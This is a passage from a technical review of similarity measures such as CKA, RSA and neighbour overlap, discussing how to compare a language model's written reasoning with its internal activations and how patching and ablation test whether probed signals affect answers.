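Some of this gap would arise even if the models agreed equally well at all distances. The rule keeps a pair that is far apart in one model only if it is close in the other, which lowers the correlation. For example, if the distances in two models follow a bivariate normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.53, the correlation between the original ranks of pairs in the closest 1% in either model is about −0.27. The −0.16 in the toy simulation, where the points within each class were in random order, may reflect the same effect.

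By that standard, 0.10 is not obviously low. The comparison is rough, because Wu and Khosla select neighbours separately for each sentence rather than by a single cut-off. They also found the same pattern with weights that decline smoothly with distance. Smooth weights avoid the sharp cut-off but still concentrate on a narrow range of distances, where noise can lower a correlation further. Showing that close pairs really agree less would require the same curve for simulated models whose agreement is known to be uniform.

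*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models before and after two kinds of training to see what changes when a model learns to reason. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate written solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model generate its own solutions and rewards those that pass an automatic check. Each row was a token from another model's solutions to hard competition problems.

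Linear CKA fell after supervised fine-tuning but stayed high after reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues show these scores only as colours in a grid of layers. They do give numbers for neighbour overlap, averaged over layers, in the form of Jaccard similarity:

| Training | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |

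Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of neighbours in common, so the scores after reinforcement learning correspond to shares of at most about 63%, 65% and 73%. Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the global geometry, almost as a rotation would, but reorganises the local geometry.

High CKA is weak evidence for the first half of that claim, since it exceeds 0.95 in the two-topic example even when everything within topics has changed. Testing the second half requires a baseline for how many neighbours any further training would replace. A solution may contain the same token dozens of times, and tiny changes could then reorder that token's nearest neighbours. The numbers also come from only one pair of models, whose reinforcement learning was unusually long.

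Chan and colleagues then turned both models into text encoders by giving them identical further training to place related texts close together. The overlap at k = 10 remained at 0.474. They describe this as irreversible reorganisation, although they tried only one kind of further training. The two encoders scored 46.19 and 46.25 on a large multilingual benchmark, and in each of the other three pairs that differed by reinforcement learning, the scores were also within 0.2 points of each other. By contrast, an encoder built from a different supervised model scored 12 points below its counterpart. Two models can therefore differ in many of their close neighbours and still perform about equally well on a wide range of tasks.

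### The same neighbours at different distances

Gröger and colleagues found earlier that agreement on close neighbours grows with capability, while growth in overall similarity mostly disappears after calibration. Wu and Khosla point out that their own conclusion is compatible with this, although the two seem to conflict, because the studies address different questions. Agreement on neighbours can be low and still grow, while overall agreement is high and flat.

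The studies also differ in what they compare, because neighbour overlap ignores the distances that RSA and CKA use. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tries to separate this difference from that of scale by comparing both identities and distances at local and global scales. It uses the same model pairs and 1,024 captioned pictures as Gröger and colleagues.

The local identity measure is neighbour overlap with k = 10. The global one builds a minimum spanning tree for each view, which is the set of links that connects all the examples with the smallest total length. For n examples, the score is the share of the n − 1 links that the two trees have in common. After calibration, both scores generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

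To include distances, the study multiplies each shared neighbour or link by

exp(−|log dₓ − log dᵧ| / τ),

where dₓ and dᵧ are its lengths in the two views after each view is rescaled. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
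| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 5% |

The study concludes that models converge on which examples are related much more than on the distances between them, and that this matters more than scale. But the falling percentages don't show that the distances differ greatly between models. If the differences in log distance followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.17, the neighbour scores would retain 85%, 37% and 6%, almost exactly the observed percentages. The distances between shared neighbours may therefore differ by less than a fifth on average. Whether that is close depends on the data, since distances in wide views often vary little.

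Stricter requirements must lower the scores, so the study also tests whether the link with model size weakens. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour score fell from 0.91 without a distance requirement to 0.38 at τ = 0.1. For vision models, it fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. The correlations fell further at stricter settings, but there the score depends on a few distances that happen to match almost exactly, and this noise would weaken any trend.

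The tree also captures less global structure than its name suggests. It always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in this study are nearest-neighbour links. This helps explain why the two identity measures correlate so strongly. In the two-topic example, only one of the tree's 99 links joins the topics. Two views that agree perfectly on the topics but not within them would have an expected tree overlap of 0.04. The study acknowledges that individual links may be short and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

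The difference between which items are neighbours and how far apart items are can therefore explain why neighbour overlap and distance-based scores show different trends with model size. It doesn't establish that scale is unimportant, because the study didn't measure whether models agree on broad groups. It also can't explain why agreement was low among dog pictures, which belong to one broad category, but mostly remained high within groups of similar sentences, because both comparisons use distances or inner products. The choice of examples is a likelier cause. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* stresses that similarity on one dataset need not carry over to another.

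A more direct test of scale would apply the same measure twice, first to the group averages and then to the rows after subtracting those averages. In the two-topic example, the subtracted rows give an ordinary CKA of 20/98, or 0.20, which equals the chance score for shuffling within topics. Comparing the averages requires more than two groups, because with only two, CKA is always 1 if the averages differ. Wu and Khosla's comparison of similar and dissimilar sentences comes closest to this test. It found little effect of scale except for sentences with the same grammatical form.

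### Reporting a range of scales

The four studies also mean different things by "local". Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures are about 1% of the set, while the smallest neighbourhood in Wu and Khosla's web samples contained 50 sentences, or 0.5%. An analyst should therefore give k both as a number and as a share of the examples, and report several values. In the two-topic example, a range of k reveals what a single value hides:

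| k | Expected overlap | Chance, shuffling all rows | Chance, shuffling within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 74 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The gap between the overlap and the ordinary chance score is widest at k = 49, the number of other items in a topic, which suggests that the views share groups of about that size. The last column confirms that they share no structure within those groups. On real data, where groups vary in size, the gap will peak less sharply.

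Each k needs its own chance scores. An analyst who reports only the k with the strongest result should take the maximum over all k in every shuffle, as with the choice of layer.

The equivalent for RBF CKA is to vary the bandwidth σ, for instance from 0.1 to 2 times the median distance, and to report the linear score alongside. The median can be a poor scale for σ when the data contain groups. In the two-topic example, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs join items from different topics, so the median is a distance between topics. When r is 0.1, typical distances within a topic are less than a quarter of the median, and a score computed with σ at the median would mostly reflect the division into topics. Scaling σ by the median distance within groups avoids this.

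## Observations within one language model: written reasoning and activations

No published study appears to encode a language model's own written reasoning separately and score it against that model's activations with CKA, RSA or neighbour overlap. Several studies come close, mostly by comparing activations with other activations or with text from another source, but none measures how similar the written reasoning and the activations are. These studies show that the score would depend on the unit of text, the pooling method, the point at which the analyst reads the activations, and how much the question shapes both views.

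The closest study is *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which examines latent reasoning, where a model works through intermediate vectors instead of written steps. It reports strong linear CKA between these vectors and explicit reasoning steps, and a linear map recovered the encoded steps from the vectors fairly well. The study concludes that the vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. This result may not carry over to ordinary activations, which accompany written reasoning rather than replace it. The vectors and the steps also concern the same problems, which could account for some of the CKA.

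*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's activations with its own visible reasoning. It expresses both in terms of vocabulary tokens and tracks them along the direction that separates faithful from unfaithful reasoning in the activations. The two paths had more similar trends when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near its end. Unlike measures of overall similarity, this score covers only one selected direction, so it is weak evidence of whether the activations and the written reasoning arrange examples alike.

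*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses RSA to compare activations from intact and corrupted versions of the same reasoning, rather than to compare written reasoning with activations.

### Tokens, steps and whole answers

An analyst could compare the two views on a set of written solutions to arithmetic problems. With one row per token, a similarity score measures whether both views distinguish the same kinds of token, such as numerals and connecting words. With one row per step, it measures whether they distinguish the same kinds of step, such as setting up a sum and carrying it out. With one row per answer, it measures whether they place the same solutions close together. Both views could separate numerals from words in every text but disagree on which solutions are similar.

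Results can differ even when the unit stays the same. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write 2,430 reasoning texts based on 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, set in 20 topics and four languages. Smaller models then read the texts, and Zhou and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens in each step. They compared texts by the positions of these vectors, the change from one step to the next, and curvature (how sharply the path bends). The table shows the average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B, using cosines for positions and changes and correlations for curvature.

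| What the texts share | Position | Change between steps | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The pattern was similar in five other models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the positions of activations depend mostly on surface features, while changes between steps depend mostly on logic. Among surface features, the first conclusion applies mainly to language, since texts on the same topic were hardly closer in position than texts with the same logic.

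Subtraction explains part of the contrast. Suppose each step's vector is the sum of an offset for the language, an offset for the topic and a part that varies from step to step. Subtracting one step's vector from the next removes both offsets, which can produce a high cosine on their own. For example, suppose two vectors share an offset with a squared length of 6, and their remaining parts each have a squared length of 1 and are orthogonal to the offset and to each other. The cosine of the two vectors is then 6/7, or about 0.86.

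Subtraction does not explain why changes match better between texts with the same logic than between texts on the same topic. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps, the similarity fell from 0.17 to 0.02, so corresponding steps have something in common. They may share more than logic, because texts with the same logic come from one template, and their corresponding steps may also match in length or sentence type.

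An analyst comparing text with activations could use changes between steps as rows in both views. This removes anything the question adds equally to every step, but it makes the rows noisier, because each difference contains the noise of two steps.

### Pooling and length

Wang and colleagues measured how much the pooling method matters when each row is a whole text. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded its final-layer activations over 128 generated tokens. They compared these activations with an image model's vectors for the pictures.

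| Pooling over generated tokens | Debiased CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| Largest value in each column | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 | 0.098 |
| Best single token position | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The chance score for neighbour overlap is about 0.01 with k = 10. The plain average scored higher than the best single position, even though Wang and colleagues had picked that position for its high score. Averaging the tokens of the prompt, which already contained the caption, gave a debiased CKA of only 0.184.

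The choice of pooling can also determine whether writing about a scene appears to make the activations more or less like the picture. In a separate retrieval test, activations averaged over the generated text shared 12.1% of their ten nearest neighbours with the pictures, compared with 7.8% for activations averaged over the caption. With last-token activations, the figures were 2.9% for the generated text and 6.2% for the caption. One likely reason is that generation stopped after 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, so the last token had no special role.

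Wang and colleagues also split each text into thirds and found that mixtures of the thirds scored higher than any single third. This held for mathematics and science questions too, where the reference was an encoding of the correct written solution. The study therefore comes close to comparing written reasoning with activations, although the model did not write the reference solutions. They suggest that mixing captures structure relevant to correctness, but the evidence is thin because 128 tokens is often too short for a solution. In their published example, which asks how many divisors 196 has, the text ends while the model is still recalling the general method. The similarity could come from the subject of the problem instead.

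Real solutions vary in length, and shorter ones give noisier averages. Suppose the content of a solution gives its vector a variance of 1, and the individual tokens vary independently around it with a variance of 100. Averaging 25 tokens leaves a noise variance of 4, and averaging 400 tokens leaves 0.25. The typical squared norm of the vector is 5 for the short solution and 1.25 for the long one. An example's influence on ordinary CKA grows with the fourth power of its vector's norm, so the short solution has 16 times as much influence, even though most of its vector is noise. Neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so in practice the noise shrinks more slowly as texts get longer.

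Solution length can also make the two views look similar. If activations drift as a text goes on, their averages over long solutions will differ systematically from those over short ones, and a text encoder's output may also vary with length. Two views that share only information about length could then score as high as the earlier views that shared only information about two topics.

*Verbalising Model's Computation* divides each reasoning text into phases by how much of it is complete, which puts texts of different lengths on a common scale. But a tenth of a 200-token solution is only 20 tokens, so its average is noisier than the average over a tenth of a longer solution. Shuffling only among solutions of similar length is a simple additional check.

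### Before and after the reasoning

Similarity scores may differ greatly depending on where in the text the activations are taken. At the end of the question, the model has not yet written its reasoning, so the activations can match the reasoning only as far as the question makes it predictable. By the end of the reasoning, the model has processed everything it wrote.

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes at both points to predict the correct answer to a question. They then tested whether a probe gave the correct answer a higher probability when the model itself answered correctly. The table shows the AUROC for two models based on Qwen2.5-7B. One had ordinary instruction training, and the other was trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

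| Task | Instruction model, before | Instruction model, after | Reasoning model, before | Reasoning model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long deductions | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Probes on activations from before the reasoning barely predicted whether the model would succeed. Probes on later activations scored much higher, but those scores do not describe a usable error detector, because computing them requires the correct answer. The later probes may also be detecting the model's conclusion, which finished reasoning tends to contain.

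Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared the two probes' probabilities for the correct answer and found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.30. They conclude that reasoning fundamentally reshapes the activations. Noise could partly explain the low correlations, since the early probes were often weak. For the base model, the early probe was right on 60% of the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, where guessing gives 50%. One probability per question also gives little information about how the questions are arranged in the activations. CKA between the activations at the two points would compare those arrangements more directly.

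When the instruction model was given reasoning written by other models, its probe accuracy moved towards that of the model that had written the text. Rows of dots, repeated questions and reasoning about unrelated problems did not improve its accuracy. Activations after the reasoning therefore depend heavily on the content of the text, and a high similarity between the two might arise because the model has just read that text. Causal tests are needed to show that the text reflects the computation that produced it.

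The end of the question is also an awkward place to compare models that differ in whether they write reasoning. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One version learned from answers alone, and another learned to write reasoning before the answer. The third was also given written reasoning, but the training gradually stopped scoring the opening tokens of that reasoning, to encourage the model to do that part internally.

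On questions about common causes, the two versions trained with reasoning were right 89.2% and 90.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the answer-only version.

At the last token of the prompt, the model computes its next word, which is usually "yes" or "no" for the answer-only version and the start of a reasoning sentence for the other two. A low CKA between the answer-only version and either of the others at that token could reflect only this difference in format, or it could mean that training on reasoning changed how the model represents the question. Comparing activations at earlier tokens of the question would help separate the two explanations.

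### Similarity that comes from the question

Written reasoning and activations both depend on the question, so they can be similar without sharing anything specific to the solution. Leaving the question out of the encoded text doesn't prevent this, because the reasoning often restates it. Wang and colleagues found that prompt repetition was a distinct phase of the texts they studied.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related problem in comparing a model's activations with a text encoder's output. In in-context learning, a model receives several labelled examples before a new case. Its activations at the labels may group the examples by label only because they encode the label. A good text encoder also groups the examples by label, since texts with the same label tend to resemble each other. The measured similarity between the activations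 and the encoder's output can therefore be high even if the activations contain nothing else about the texts. The paper calls this similarity a background value.

Examples that have the same structure but no words in common can control for shared wording. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used short patterns for this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. For example, the rule ABBA became "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last position for 50 sequences per rule in each vocabulary and computed RBF CKA between the two vocabularies' activations. CKA was higher in the middle layers, which they interpret as evidence that these layers represent the rule separately from the words.

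Three of the six rules in this test used three symbols, and the other three used four. Two views that encoded only sequence length would have a CKA of 1, so the score alone doesn't show that the model represents the rules. A separate probe test, which used only four-symbol rules, provides stronger evidence that it does. Probes trained on one vocabulary recognised the rules in the other vocabulary best in the middle layers. Neither test involved written reasoning, but an analyst could apply the same idea to solutions that use the same calculation in different settings.

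When analysts can't construct the examples, they can try to remove the question's influence statistically. Cui, Kumar and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They pointed out that even random networks can have high CKA and RSA scores, because inputs that are alike before processing often remain alike afterwards. Their method has three steps:

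1. Build a table K₀ of the similarities between the inputs themselves.
2. For each view's similarity table K, find the multiple of K₀ that fits it best. By least squares, the multiplier is α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩, where ⟨ ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K, and compare what remains of the two views.

If all the tables are centred Gram matrices, the cosine between the remainders depends on only three CKA scores. Let a be the CKA between text and activations, b the CKA between activations and question, and c the CKA between text and question. The adjusted score is

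(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

This is the formula for a partial correlation. If a is 0.80 and both b and c are 0.50, the adjusted score is 0.73, so the question explains little of the similarity. If a is still 0.80 but b is 0.85 and c is 0.90, the adjusted score falls to 0.15. Subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, in which case the remainders are not valid Gram matrices and software may need a further correction.

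For written reasoning, K₀ would come from an encoding of the questions. The adjustment can remove too little, because it subtracts one fixed multiple of the whole table. Suppose the question encoding contains two equally strong patterns, topic and length. The activations and the text each contain topic and an equally strong pattern of their own, and all four patterns are uncorrelated. Then a, b and c are all 0.50, and the adjusted score is 0.33, although the activations and the text share only topic, which the question completely determines.

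Alternatively, the analyst can predict every column of each view from the question encoding and compare the views' prediction errors. In this example, that would reduce the similarity to 0. They must fit the predictions on other questions to avoid the overfitting described earlier. Neither approach removes the effect of aspects of the question that the encoding misses.

An analyst who samples several solutions to the same question doesn't need a question encoder. The analyst can instead subtract the question's average from each solution's row in both views, which leaves the differences between solutions, such as a different method or an arithmetic error.

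Adjusting for the question also removes information about its difficulty, which may help predict errors. An analyst who wants to combine the two signals should therefore report their similarity both with and without the adjustment.

### The model as its own text encoder

Using the model under study to encode its written reasoning adds another source of similarity, because the same weights produce both views. This is true even if the analyst leaves out the question and so avoids recomputing exactly the same vectors. For example, if the model represents numerals with an unusually large component along one direction, solutions with many numerals will stand out in both views. The solutions do differ in how many numerals they contain, but the size of the effect on CKA depends on how this particular model represents them. If the numeral pattern made up half the variation in each view, and the rest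 of each view's variation formed one pattern unrelated to the other's, CKA would be 0.50.

Wang and colleagues had models encode each other's texts, and the effect of the encoder was hard to predict. When Qwen3-14B encoded its own texts, their similarity to the pictures rose steadily as the average included more tokens. When it encoded OLMo3-7B-Think's texts, the similarity rose and then fell. Yet when OLMo3 was the encoder, Qwen3's texts scored higher than OLMo3's own. Wang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the text mattered more in that case than whether the same model wrote and encoded it.

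An encoder from the same family may not be independent enough. In the same study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B produced similar curves for the same texts, while the curve from gpt-oss-20B, which comes from another developer, differed more. Using at least two encoders from other families, along with simple word counts, is safer. If they agree, the result is less likely to depend on one encoder's geometry.

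The sentence encoder in *SemCoT* works on a language model's embeddings, so it is not fully independent of that model. It was trained on matched pairs, each containing a reasoning text and a condensed version written by GPT-4o-mini. This suits comparisons of overall meaning, but it may teach the encoder to ignore details that the condensed version omits, including the step where a solution went wrong.

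### Designing a direct comparison

A direct comparison could begin with 200 questions and ten sampled solutions to each. The questions should be hard enough for the solutions to differ. The analyst would encode only the written reasoning, using the outside encoders, and save activations from several evenly spaced layers. Debiased CKA between the activations from each solution and four different encodings would then separate the main sources of similarity:

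| Encoding paired with the activations | What the two views can share |
|---|---|
| The same solution | The question, the model's habits and details of that solution |
| Another solution to the same question | The question and the model's habits |
| The question alone | The question |
| A solution to a different question | No match specific to the row |

The difference between the first two scores matters most. If they were 0.70 and 0.66, most of the similarity would come from the question and from habits that recur across solutions to it. The analyst can repeat the second comparison with many random pairings, shuffling within groups, to estimate the range of differences expected by chance. The analyst can also subtract each question's average and repeat the comparison, so large differences between questions no longer dominate CKA.

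Neighbour overlap needs the same restriction, for the reason given in the two-topic example. Among ten solutions to one question, the chance score with k = 3 is 3/9, or about 0.33.

The analyst should repeat the comparison for at least two units:

- **Whole answers:** average the activations over all generated tokens, and report the last token separately. Check the result again among solutions of similar length.
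- **Reasoning steps:** make sure that the encoded text and the activations cover the same tokens, then compare both the steps themselves and the changes between them. Shuffles must respect the fact that steps from one solution belong together.

If each row represents a token, rows are hard to match when the encoder splits text differently from the language model. The similarity score may also largely reflect whether both views separate common types of word.

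The analyst needs to test several layers because the best one may depend on which tokens are used. Wang and colleagues found that late layers matched the pictures best for generated tokens, and intermediate layers matched them best for prompt tokens. Averaging across layers did about as well as the best single layer but no better. Reporting scores for every layer tested would show whether a high score is typical or limited to one layer. For each layer, the analyst should also report scores at the end of the question and at the end of the reasoning, since only activations at the end of the reasoning can include the effects of the written reasoning.

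Finally, the encoders need to be tested for sensitivity to errors. Wu and Khosla's method of altering sentences can be adapted by changing "15 − 4 = 11" to "15 − 4 = 12" in a solution and comparing how far the encoding moves with how far it moves after a harmless rewording. If the error moves the encoding less than the rewording does, a similarity score based on that encoder will mostly fail to reflect whether the text and activations agree about arithmetic mistakes.

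## Interventions: whether shared structure affects the answer

A text encoding and a model's activations can arrange solutions in the same way even if the model doesn't use that arrangement to produce its answers. Suppose that, in the earlier example of four answers, the next layer multiplies the subject column of the activations by 1 and the correctness column by 0. Correctness is still decodable, since a probe can extract it perfectly from the activations, and a text encoding that contained only correctness would have a CKA of 0.71 with them. But the model doesn't use correctness, since changing that column would have no effect on the answer.

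A model can also use information that is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed objects, but changing those activations could flip the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count easily, but changing the activations that encoded it had no effect on the answer.

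Activations can help flag wrong answers even if the model does not use the information decoded from them, because an error detector only needs that information to be decodable. Whether the model uses the information matters to someone who wants to repair the answers, or to claim that the written reasoning reflects the computation behind them.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context.

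Ablation removes something instead. Researchers may set an activation to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. To remove a single direction, they subtract the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w,

where w is a vector of length 1, often the weights of a probe. If the answer changes, the model may have needed what they removed.

Patching and ablation can give conflicting results for the same component. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when the sum of three components is above zero, and "Rome" otherwise. Each component is 3 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. Copying any one component from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which flips the answer to "Paris", so each component is sufficient. Setting any one component to zero in the Eiffel Tower run leaves 6, so the answer stays the same and no single component is necessary.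 *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that neither effect limits the size of the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore recommends testing in both directions, and warns against treating a successful patch as proof that the mechanism found is the only one.

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation's first column is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but later layers don't use it. They do use the second column, which is 0 for both prompts. Patching only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the activation for the Colosseum prompt, whose answer is Rome, from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second column can now push the output towards "Paris", although the model never uses either column to tell the cities apart. *Is This the Subspace You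 Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common it is in practice.

### Similar activations in different models

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested whether models with similar activations also reason alike, using 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Its scores compare different models on the same problem, not one model's written reasoning with its own activations, so the results apply here only by analogy.

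They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In each model, they took the decision point to be the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

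However, a model may not decide on its answer at the layer where correctness becomes decodable. CKA between models with random weights was 0.864, so the trained models' 0.875 is weak evidence that they learned anything in common. Similarity also didn't track behaviour. Pairs of models had a CKA of 0.951 on problems they answered differently and 0.906 on those they answered alike, although ordinary CKA rises in smaller samples, which may explain part of the gap.

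A probe trained on one model's activations predicted whether another model's answer was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 62.9%, so the gain was about three percentage points. Some of that gain may come from differences in problem difficulty, since many models tend to get the same problems wrong.

Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the correctness probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. There were only five such problems, so if each model answered each problem once, 1.5% is about one answer out of 70. A larger test used problems that at least 10 models had solved, with 60 to 100 problems per model. An average of 5.5% of answers changed across eight models.

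They call the correctness information epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the computation without affecting it. But they tested only problems that a model and most of the other models had answered correctly. A signal that influences a model on harder problems might have no effect on these.

### Error signals within one model

Yuan and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers using the signal their probe detected. On complete solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95. They first steered the model by subtracting α times the activation's component along the probe's direction, so that α = 1 removes the component and larger values reverse it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% at α = 8. The accuracy of a 7B model from the same family rose from 60% to at most 64%.

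They also took activations from a correct solution and inserted them into a new attempt at the same problem, either whole or blended with the attempt's own activations. This test used problems that the model only sometimes solved.

| Change to the activations | 3B model, % right | 7B model, % right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 |
| Replaced with those from a correct solution | 35 | 33 |
| Blend, 30% from the correct solution | 52 | 20 |
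| Blend, 50% from the correct solution | 0 | 7 |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65 | 47 |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61 | 47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The 7B model's rise from 33% to 47% is only weak evidence against that conclusion. All the 7B scores match multiples of 1/15, so the gain may be only two answers out of 15.

Two further tests did not change the activations. Using the probe to pick the best of 12 sampled solutions gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. Asking the model to try again raised accuracy by only one point, even when the retries were limited to answers known to be wrong. These results show that the signal is hard to exploit, but not whether the model uses it. The probe's weak result at picking solutions also suggests that much of the 0.95 comes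 from separating hard problems from easy ones.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. In all five model variants they tested, a probe separated altered contexts from intact ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from the probe's training data. But the same probe could not predict which errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

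The probe was trained only to separate altered contexts from intact ones. If it gives nearly every altered context a score close to the maximum, the small differences between those scores need not reflect how much harm an error will do. A probe trained on the final outcomes might do better. The models were also weak at the task. The four variants without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the intact problems, so there were few right answers that an error could make wrong.

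Goel and colleagues intervened on the text, not on the activations. When the probe detected an error, one method had the model write the preceding step again. For Qwen2.5-3B, this corrected the answers to 21 of 65 altered problems but made 16 correct answers wrong. The probe detected errors far less often afterwards, but accuracy did not improve to match, so they suggest that the direction it uses may not directly cause wrong answers. However, the new step could also be wrong. They claim only that the information is decodable and leave activation patching to future work.

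### Choosing layers by CKA

Of these four studies, only *The System Prompt Illusion* used CKA to decide where to intervene. It tested 17 models with 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of the user's query. At each layer, it computed CKA between activations with and without the instructions. It then patched activations from the run without instructions into the five layers with the lowest CKA, and did the same for the five with the highest. The outcome was the share of lines that looked like code in the answers to ten programming questions.

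In 16 of the 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the output more than patching the other layers did, by at least 0.01. In the three largest models, the change was above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the others. The study presents this as causal confirmation that the layers CKA identifies are responsible for the change in behaviour.

The test's design accounts for some of this result. Swapping activations between two runs does almost nothing when the activations are nearly identical. A high CKA makes a small effect likely, though it doesn't guarantee that the activations are nearly identical. A fairer test would match the size of the change at both sets of layers.

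The study also trained probes to identify the type of instruction from the change in activations. The probes were more than 85% accurate at every layer of the 14 models tested (chance was 21%), even where CKA was close to 1. For safety instructions, CKA barely fell at most layers, and the study concludes that models register these instructions without acting on them deeply.

That does not follow from the CKA scores. The study proves that a small change in activations lowers CKA in proportion to the square of its size, so halving the change quarters the drop. A safety instruction could therefore work through a small change in one direction and barely lower CKA. The patching test doesn't settle the question either, because it measured lines of code, not refusals.

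### When an intervention fails

An intervention that doesn't change the answer may have removed too little. Suppose a layer stores correctness in two identical columns and a probe reads only the first. Removing that column disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second column just as well, and so can the model.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then removed one direction after another, retraining the probe each time, until either no linear probe beat chance or a preset limit was reached. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated 78% to 98% of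 their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of directions of the same size eliminated less than 4%.

This weakens two of the negative results. Yuan and colleagues steered along a single direction. Usama and Chang removed the main components of the probe's weights, but a probe for a yes-or-no question has only one set of weights, so their ablation may also act on roughly one direction. Neither study reports retraining the probe afterwards to check that the information was gone.

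Intervening at the layer where a probe works best, as Yuan and colleagues did, raises a similar problem. Jiang trained a 12-layer language model to track nested brackets. The probe worked best at the last layer, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

Jiang's results may not carry over to error signals, though. In Jiang's tasks, the probed quantity was the answer itself, so a model that lost it could hardly succeed. But a model can solve a sum without representing whether its solution is wrong. In one of Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance but did not change the model's accuracy, as we would expect for a signal the model does not use.

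The other common reply is that the intervention pushed activations outside their usual range. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures with three common methods. They are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also trigger pathways that are normally inactive, in which case the intervention's success or failure may be misleading.

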